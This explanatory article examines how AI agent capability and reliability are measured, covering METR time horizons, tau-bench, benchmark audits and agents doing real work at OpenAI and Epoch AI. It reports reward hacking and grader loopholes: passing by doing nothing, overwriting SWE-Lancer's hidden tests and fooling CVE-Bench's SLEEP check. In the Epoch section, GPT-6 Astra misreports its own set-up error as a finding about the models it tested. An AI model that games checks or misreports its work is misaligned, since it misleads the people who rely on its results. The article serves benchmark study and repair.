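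Poor tooling may have held back computer use. OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. This explanation is weaker for WebArena, where agents can choose numbered elements without aiming at coordinates. METR's Thomas Kwa, in a January 2026 note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, also mentions poor perception. Whatever the cause, agents were failing at very brief tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* observes that the best systems of the time completed only a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks.

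Computer-use agents have improved a lot since then. If every OSWorld task took about two and a half minutes (the students' median time, adjusted for their failures), METR's formula would convert a score of 90% into a horizon of roughly half an hour. With a slope twice as steep, the horizon would be nine minutes, and results on tasks this short can't show which estimate is right.

OSWorld 2.0 is a better guide, because its median task takes a person 1.6 hours. If all its tasks took that long, Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6% in June 2026 would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes, and Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7% would imply a little over an hour. METR's software estimates for 2026 include at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. So computer-use horizons have grown a lot, but they are probably still tens of times shorter than software horizons. This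 is a rough comparison between different models, and OSWorld 2.0's completion rate gives no partial credit.

A time horizon makes little sense for tasks whose length hardly affects their difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes, which extrapolates to a 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes. Finding an answer in a long video may take no more steps than finding one in a short video. METR excluded benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job in the SWE-Lancer benchmark didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

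A critic on the AI news site Transformer objects that these benchmarks don't provide independent support for METR's trend, because many of their human times are also guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them. This is a fair objection to treating nine similar curves as nine separate confirmations. It applies less to the gap between software and computer use, since shared flaws would tend to make the results more alike.

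### Errors in the human times

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 suite. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry measured the accuracy of the times using tasks that had several timed attempts or both an estimate and a measured time. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. A task that an expert estimates at 16 hours could therefore easily take 5 hours or 50.

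Time estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high than too low. If many tasks really take ten hours and the estimates scatter around that figure, the tasks listed at 25 hours were mostly overestimated. An agent that completes them will look more capable than it is.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records two hours. Kwa defends this because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He accepts, however, that treating a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would increase the measured lengths.

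The testers' lack of context made their times longer, as METR acknowledges, and the most skilled engineers would also have been faster than METR's contractors. But *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which converts another machine-learning benchmark into human time, points out that METR let people use AI assistance on the RE-Bench tasks. They would presumably have taken longer without it.

ErnestScribbler worked out how much all this matters in a reanalysis of 29 November 2026. METR treats each task's human time as an exact number, whereas the reanalysis carries the uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend:

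- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the spread between testers moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that affects every task equally doesn't change the ratios between horizons or the doubling time, but an error that affects only long tasks changes both. Suppose METR's listed times for the longest tasks are twice the true ones, so that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 6 hours instead of 12, while GPT-4's stays at 3.5 minutes. The average doubling time between the two models then rises from about 138 days to 159. Between o3, whose horizon was about two hours, and Opus 4.6, it rises from less than four months to more than six. Kwa credits a colleague,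 Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such an error could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, that stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check it.

People's failures also affect what counts as human level. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* drops the fixed 50% threshold and defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than METR's testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual one over the same period. Because people fail more often on longer tasks, a model can be more reliable than they are even when its own success rate is low. But if many of the testers failed for reasons unrelated to the tasks' difficulty, as Kwa says, this measure overstates the models' ability.

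### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a function f that can bend but never slope downwards:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log<sub>2</sub> t)

Here α is a model's ability, while β and f are the same for all models. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the value f predicts, and allows for similarities between related tasks.

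The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task in METR's suite is not much harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both versions of the new curve did better than a logistic curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction makes little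 difference to recent estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores α without converting them into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart seems to track ability well even where its time estimates are wrong. This may be because a model's score depends on its results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch covers only a small part of it.

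Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours, the limit of the data they used. If difficulty levelled off there, a modest improvement in a model could raise its time horizon from one working week to several. If difficulty rose more steeply, real progress would barely change the horizon. METR's November 2026 estimates for GPT-6 Astra are already above 30 hours.

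### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the task suite

Cotra reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. The model's successes on the many shorter tasks rule out a very low horizon, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so it can't show the failures on 50-hour tasks that would rule out a very high one.

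Because there is so little data on long tasks, the estimate also depends on results from very short ones. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. If a model passes only 90% of the tasks for which the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon increases.

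Barry demonstrated this by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because the others had enough failures on long tasks to keep their curves from shifting much.

Other reasonable changes to the analysis also lower the figure:

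| Change | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks and correct for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

To correct for noise in the task lengths, Barry added more noise, watched how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This method is very imprecise, since adding about as much noise as the data already contains could leave the horizon unchanged or increase it by 150%.

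The drop from leaving out the public tasks comes almost entirely from four machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts at each, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem. If he's right, the result is legitimate, but four tasks still account for nearly five hours of the model's estimated time horizon.

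Most of these changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours is probably too high. The resulting estimates generally stay within the published interval, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these changes. Kwa says METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in one or two years, so the tasks aren't a random sample. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical study that uses METR's records of individual runs, lists filtering tasks by their outcomes as one of five possible sources of bias.

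The 80% horizon is even less certain. Barry's alternative curves raise it by up to 100% for recent models, which suggests that METR's figures are too low, but Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too high. Two numbers determine METR's whole curve, so improvement on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Anyone planning to rely on an agent without checking its work should treat this figure with particular caution.

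### Passes that reviewers take away

Reward hacking adds a different kind of error, because the grader records a success when the agent exploited the scoring instead of completing the task as intended. METR's software flags suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then examine each flagged run and decide its final score before METR fits the time-horizon curve.

These decisions can change a horizon considerably. Suppose an agent passes half of its 12-hour tasks, but a fifth of those passes are reward hacks, so its legitimate success rate at that length is 40%. If its 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and the slope of the curve stays the same, counting the hacks as failures reduces its 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 6.5.

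Re-scoring leaves some uncertainty. Hacks that nobody flags still count as successes, and counting a flagged run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to do the task without the shortcut.

### Direction, rate and hours

Time horizons on METR's kind of task have clearly risen sharply. In the January 2026 suite, the upper end of GPT-4's interval is 6.9 minutes and the lower end of Claude Opus 4.5's is 170 minutes, about 25 times higher. None of the known errors is nearly large enough to explain that gap. METR's study of other domains found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, although self-driving improved much more slowly than software.

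The rate at which time horizons have grown in the past is fairly well established. METR's estimates of the doubling time for software tasks range from about three to seven months, depending mainly on the starting year, and errors that affect all tasks equally barely change them. The recent acceleration is less certain because it depends on long tasks whose human completion times are mostly guesses.

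Extrapolating from time-horizon estimates is even riskier. Moss found four trend shapes that fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. In a forecasting model that Kwa discussed in January 2026, changing one assumption about how quickly the doublings speed up could move the predicted arrival of an automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050.

The exact number of hours in a time-horizon estimate is not very reliable. Kwa, a main author of the original paper, says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but Kwa thinks it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

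## τ-bench: whether an agent succeeds every time

A 50% time horizon describes tasks that an agent fails half the time, so it doesn't help a shop that wants an agent to issue refunds on its own. The shop needs to know whether the agent will handle the same request correctly every time, for every customer. In 2024, researchers at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released τ-bench (tau-bench) to measure this. The name stands for "tool-agent-user".

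### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them.

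The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the others itself. At the airline, the free baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership level and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle.

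The grader makes two checks, and the agent must pass both:

1. The final database must be identical to the correct one. In this task, the only change should be the return of the bottle.
2. The agent's messages must contain the information the customer asked for, here "54.04" and "41.64".

The conversation can take any course, but the checks work only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote instructions that turned out to be ambiguous. The checks can still miss a broken rule. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm violates the policy but still passes.

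### Counting repeated successes

Researchers who test code generation often report pass@k (at least one success in k attempts), because a program can test all k solutions and keep a good one. A customer-service agent usually gets one conversation with each customer, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (success in all k attempts).

To estimate both, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then average these quantities over all tasks:

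pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b attempts from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The second formula therefore gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task. The ten attempts can form 120 different groups of three, and 56 of these groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. Every group of three contains at least one success, because only two attempts failed, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

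Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler than using the formula, but it overstates pass^k on average. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, the true pass^2 is 25%. When the success rate is measured from two attempts, its square averages 37.5%, while the formula's estimate averages 25%.

In these formulas, n must be the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the error that results from using the number of unit tests for a single submission instead. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests would then get a pass@5 of 98%, although the agent made only one attempt and it failed.

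GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models in the 2024 experiments, had a pass^1 of 61.2% in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. But its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%, meaning it could handle fewer than one in four requests correctly eight times in a row.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25%, it made a decision the policy ruled out, such as exchanging one item by itself when the customer wanted to exchange two and the policy allowed only one exchange. In the remaining 19%, it dealt with only part of the request.

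GPT-4o also relied less on the shop's policy than its score there suggests. Without the policy, the score fell by only 4.4 points, to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the shop tasks it solved. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, removing the policy lowered its score from 33.2% to 10.8%.

### Two agents that both average 80%

An average success rate can't tell us what pass^k will be. It also matters how the successes are spread across tasks. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest:

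| Measure | 80% chance on every task | Always solves four fifths, never the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass^1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass^2 | 64% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| pass@8 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage, because its owner can find out which requests it gets wrong and send those to a person. The other agent could fail on any request, though a second attempt will usually work if someone notices the failure.

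Real agents are somewhere in between. If GPT-4o had the same 61.2% chance on every shop task, its pass^8 would be only 2%. The actual figure was just under 25%, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others.

On METR's tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always passed a third, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task in the mixed third, its pass^8 on the whole set would be about 33%. If it instead had a 50% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be 0.4%.

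Analyses of METR's other runs support this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The paper also cites a calculation that the task length at which agents succeed four times in a row half the time was, on average, about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent, it would be about seven times shorter, given the average slope of METR's curves.

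### Passing by doing nothing

Passing every time means little if the grader accepts the wrong behaviour. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, for instance. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does and says nothing also passes.

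That agent would score 38% on the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o's 35.2%. Its results would be the same on every trial, so its pass^8 would also be 38%. GPT-4o must have failed some of the impossible tasks, presumably by making changes that the policy forbids.

Zhu and colleagues found a second loophole in tasks where the grader searches the agent's messages for text from the database. An agent that sends the customer the entire database passes these tasks too, which would raise its airline score to 40%.

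These findings come from a study of how agent benchmarks go wrong in general. The researchers reviewed 17 benchmarks and earlier reports of problems, and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three parts:

- *Task validity*: an agent can do the task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.
- *Outcome validity*: a passing grade means that the agent really did the task.
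- *Reporting*: the developers publish the benchmark's known weaknesses, the statistical uncertainty and suitable comparisons.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks they examined, which lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points.

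The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a security benchmark. One kind of attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The grader looked only for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass without making the database pause. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5%.

Running a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing and would have exposed the airline problem before release, but it wouldn't have revealed wrong answer keys. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a review that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. When they tested models on only the other 26, accuracy rose significantly. GPT-4o's score of 35.2% is therefore a poor guide to how well it could have served real airline customers.

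Newer benchmarks have kept the simulated customer. τ²-bench, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, adds a telecoms company where the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through a repair as well as change records itself. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for searches, bookings, changes and cancellations across several kinds of service.

### How small errors add up

Errors in a chain of steps compound by the same arithmetic as pass^k. At 99% per step and with no repairs, an agent's chance of completing 100 independent steps is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. More generally, if p is the chance of getting a step right, the chance of success falls to s after H steps:

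H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps when p is 99%, and the same chance of completing 693 steps when p is 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long.

This model understates the success rate of agents that check their work. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error in place, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Steps also aren't independent. A misread instruction can spoil 20 steps in a row, which concentrates the errors in fewer attempts and leaves more attempts with none. But one error can also make the next more likely.

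Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

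The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers to find out what was causing the decline. Even with a history of only correct answers, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Much larger models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but they too made more mistakes when the history contained their own wrong answers.

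Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, didn't have this problem. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong. They didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning, which may be why.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions that a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy:

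| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied accuracy per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The formula above gives the values in the last column. GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.05 points. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which answered without reasoning, completed no more than six steps.

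Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, and the models tested are all from 2025. A model can also add the numbers in any order, so the single-reply test doesn't require a true chain of steps. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

A later experiment in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* found that making a task longer can make the same steps harder. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic in which each result depended on the previous one. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in 573. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the difference.

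### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding model to human time instead. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Success then declines like the radioactivity of an isotope, and the 50% time horizon T<sub>50</sub> is the agent's half-life:

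chance of success = 0.5<sup>t / T<sub>50</sub></sup>

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task.

The model also predicts every other horizon from the 50% one. The formula gives 0.8 when t / T<sub>50</sub> is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same method, the 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

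METR's published figures give shorter 80% horizons than this:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Actual ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | At least 5 hours | A little over 3 hours | About 0.2 or less |

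Ord had only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet pair and considered the difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.5 is much harder to reconcile with the model. Even if its 80% horizon were twice as long, as some alternative curves suggest for recent models, the ratio would be only 0.19.

Ord later withdrew the constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter κ (kappa) to the formula:

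chance of success = 0.5<sup>(t / T<sub>50</sub>)<sup>κ</sup></sup>

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer, so agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond the 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, which imply 80% horizons between 0.15 and 0.28 times the 50% horizon. This range fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet but still not Opus 4.5.

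The value for people was lower still, at about 0.37. Ord had already noticed that METR's human testers did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave about 6% succeeding at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but the figures also combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

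The conclusion about agents has a similar problem. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains that a falling failure rate across tasks doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through any one task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, 58% success at one hour would imply 34% at two hours. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

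The evidence is against a single half-life for all tasks, but Ord's idea could still hold within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks help test this only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and the experiment with chains of arithmetic shows that it isn't always.

### Why a 99% horizon is so hard to measure

These curves differ most at the high success rates that matter for unsupervised work. For the agent in the earlier worked example, METR's logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of 44 seconds, while a Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons gives 18 seconds. The half-life model, which uses only the 50% horizon of 12 hours, gives 10 minutes.

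METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole January 2026 suite. Even if an agent passed all 300 tasks in a range, its true failure rate there could be as high as 1%. The tasks have to be varied because a narrow set might leave out the kind of task that the agent would fail in use.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. None of the audited benchmarks in earlier sections comes close to this standard.

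### Whether reliability has risen as fast as accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, borrowed a broader definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided it into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all, and tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

| Dimension | Question | Finding |
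| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time? | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Does it cope with tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions? | Most models cope with failures and new formats, but rewording still lowers some models' scores |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Confidence is more accurate on average, but often doesn't identify the tasks it will fail |
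| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm does it do? | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The tests used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves web browsing and files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

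They then averaged the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. They may be able to do a task in more ways, and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

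It would be easy to read too much into the slow rise. The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, and for consistency of outcomes they average this quantity over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task:

(2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>

An agent that always succeeds has a consistency score of 1, and so does one that always fails. The two agents that average 80% score 0.36 and 1. An agent that improves from 20% to 80% on every task stays at 0.36, although its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.03% to 33%. The consistency score can therefore stay flat while pass^k rises by an amount a customer would notice.

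The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The researchers turned off random variation in the models' answers where they could, so agents may be less consistent in normal use.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. For example, unpredictable failures might not matter once they become rare enough. But they think agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that current kinds of agent will get there. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't expect agents to become perfectly reliable in about three years, as a straight-line projection would suggest.

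## Agents given real work

Researchers chose or wrote the tasks in every benchmark so far to test agents, so the tasks usually have clear instructions and a result that someone can check. In 2026, several organisations also measured agents on work that people needed done anyway. Agents fail much more of this work than their benchmark results suggest. They are improving at it quickly, though, and part of the gap comes from different ways of counting time and success.

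### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its own researchers use coding agents, in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
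| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had explained its method in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an AI agent to classify each session as a success or a failure, and sorted the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method before November, so some details may have changed.

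Leaving out uncertain outcomes could skew the measured success rate substantially. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier can classify only 60 of them as successes or failures. If 46% of those 60 succeed, there are about 28 known successes, and the true rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40.

The requirement that nobody intervenes is also strict. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so an agent that doesn't finish alone may still save a researcher some time.

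Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. One reason for the low rate may be that this code has to work with the rest of a large system.

OpenAI's researchers also say that agents are good at fixing faults in the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

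The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How the choice of tasks can bias the trend

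OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. It could overstate or understate that improvement.

As people learn what agents are good at, they may delegate more of that work, which can raise the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code, and agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving code tasks throughout. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

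People may also trust better agents with harder work. Suppose the agents improve by ten percentage points on both monitoring and harder tasks, but monitoring falls from 40% to 10% of their work. Their overall success rate then falls from 47% to 40%.

In September, OpenAI found notable growth in technical help and in monitoring, which agents are especially good at. Researchers were also delegating more long and high-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex users more broadly and found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

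Grouping tasks by how long they take a person removes some of the bias from longer tasks, because those tasks move into a different group. It doesn't remove the bias that arises if tasks of the same length become harder, or if researchers learn to write better instructions.

Still, the mix of tasks would have to change a lot to explain the whole increase. With the two kinds of work above, monitoring would have to grow from nothing to 39% of all tasks to raise the success rate from 25% to 46%. OpenAI's agents have probably improved a lot at delegated work, but we can't tell exactly how much from its figures.

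### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October, in which six models attempted tasks in five categories. Epoch AI graded the results against the same requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

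Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

In the October round, the models typically did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or learning from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

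In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. The agent then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A mistake like this can do more harm than a crash, because a reader who doesn't check the set-up will believe the result.

In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's style. Its chart contained so much information that it was hard to read, whereas Epoch AI's own designer made a simple one.

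As with other partial scores, 65% doesn't mean the agent did 65% of the job, and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

The test is also harder than Epoch AI's work as a whole. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI has now partly automated that job. If it keeps removing tasks that agents can do, no model will ever meet the standard on the remaining tasks, no matter how much of the organisation's work agents take over.

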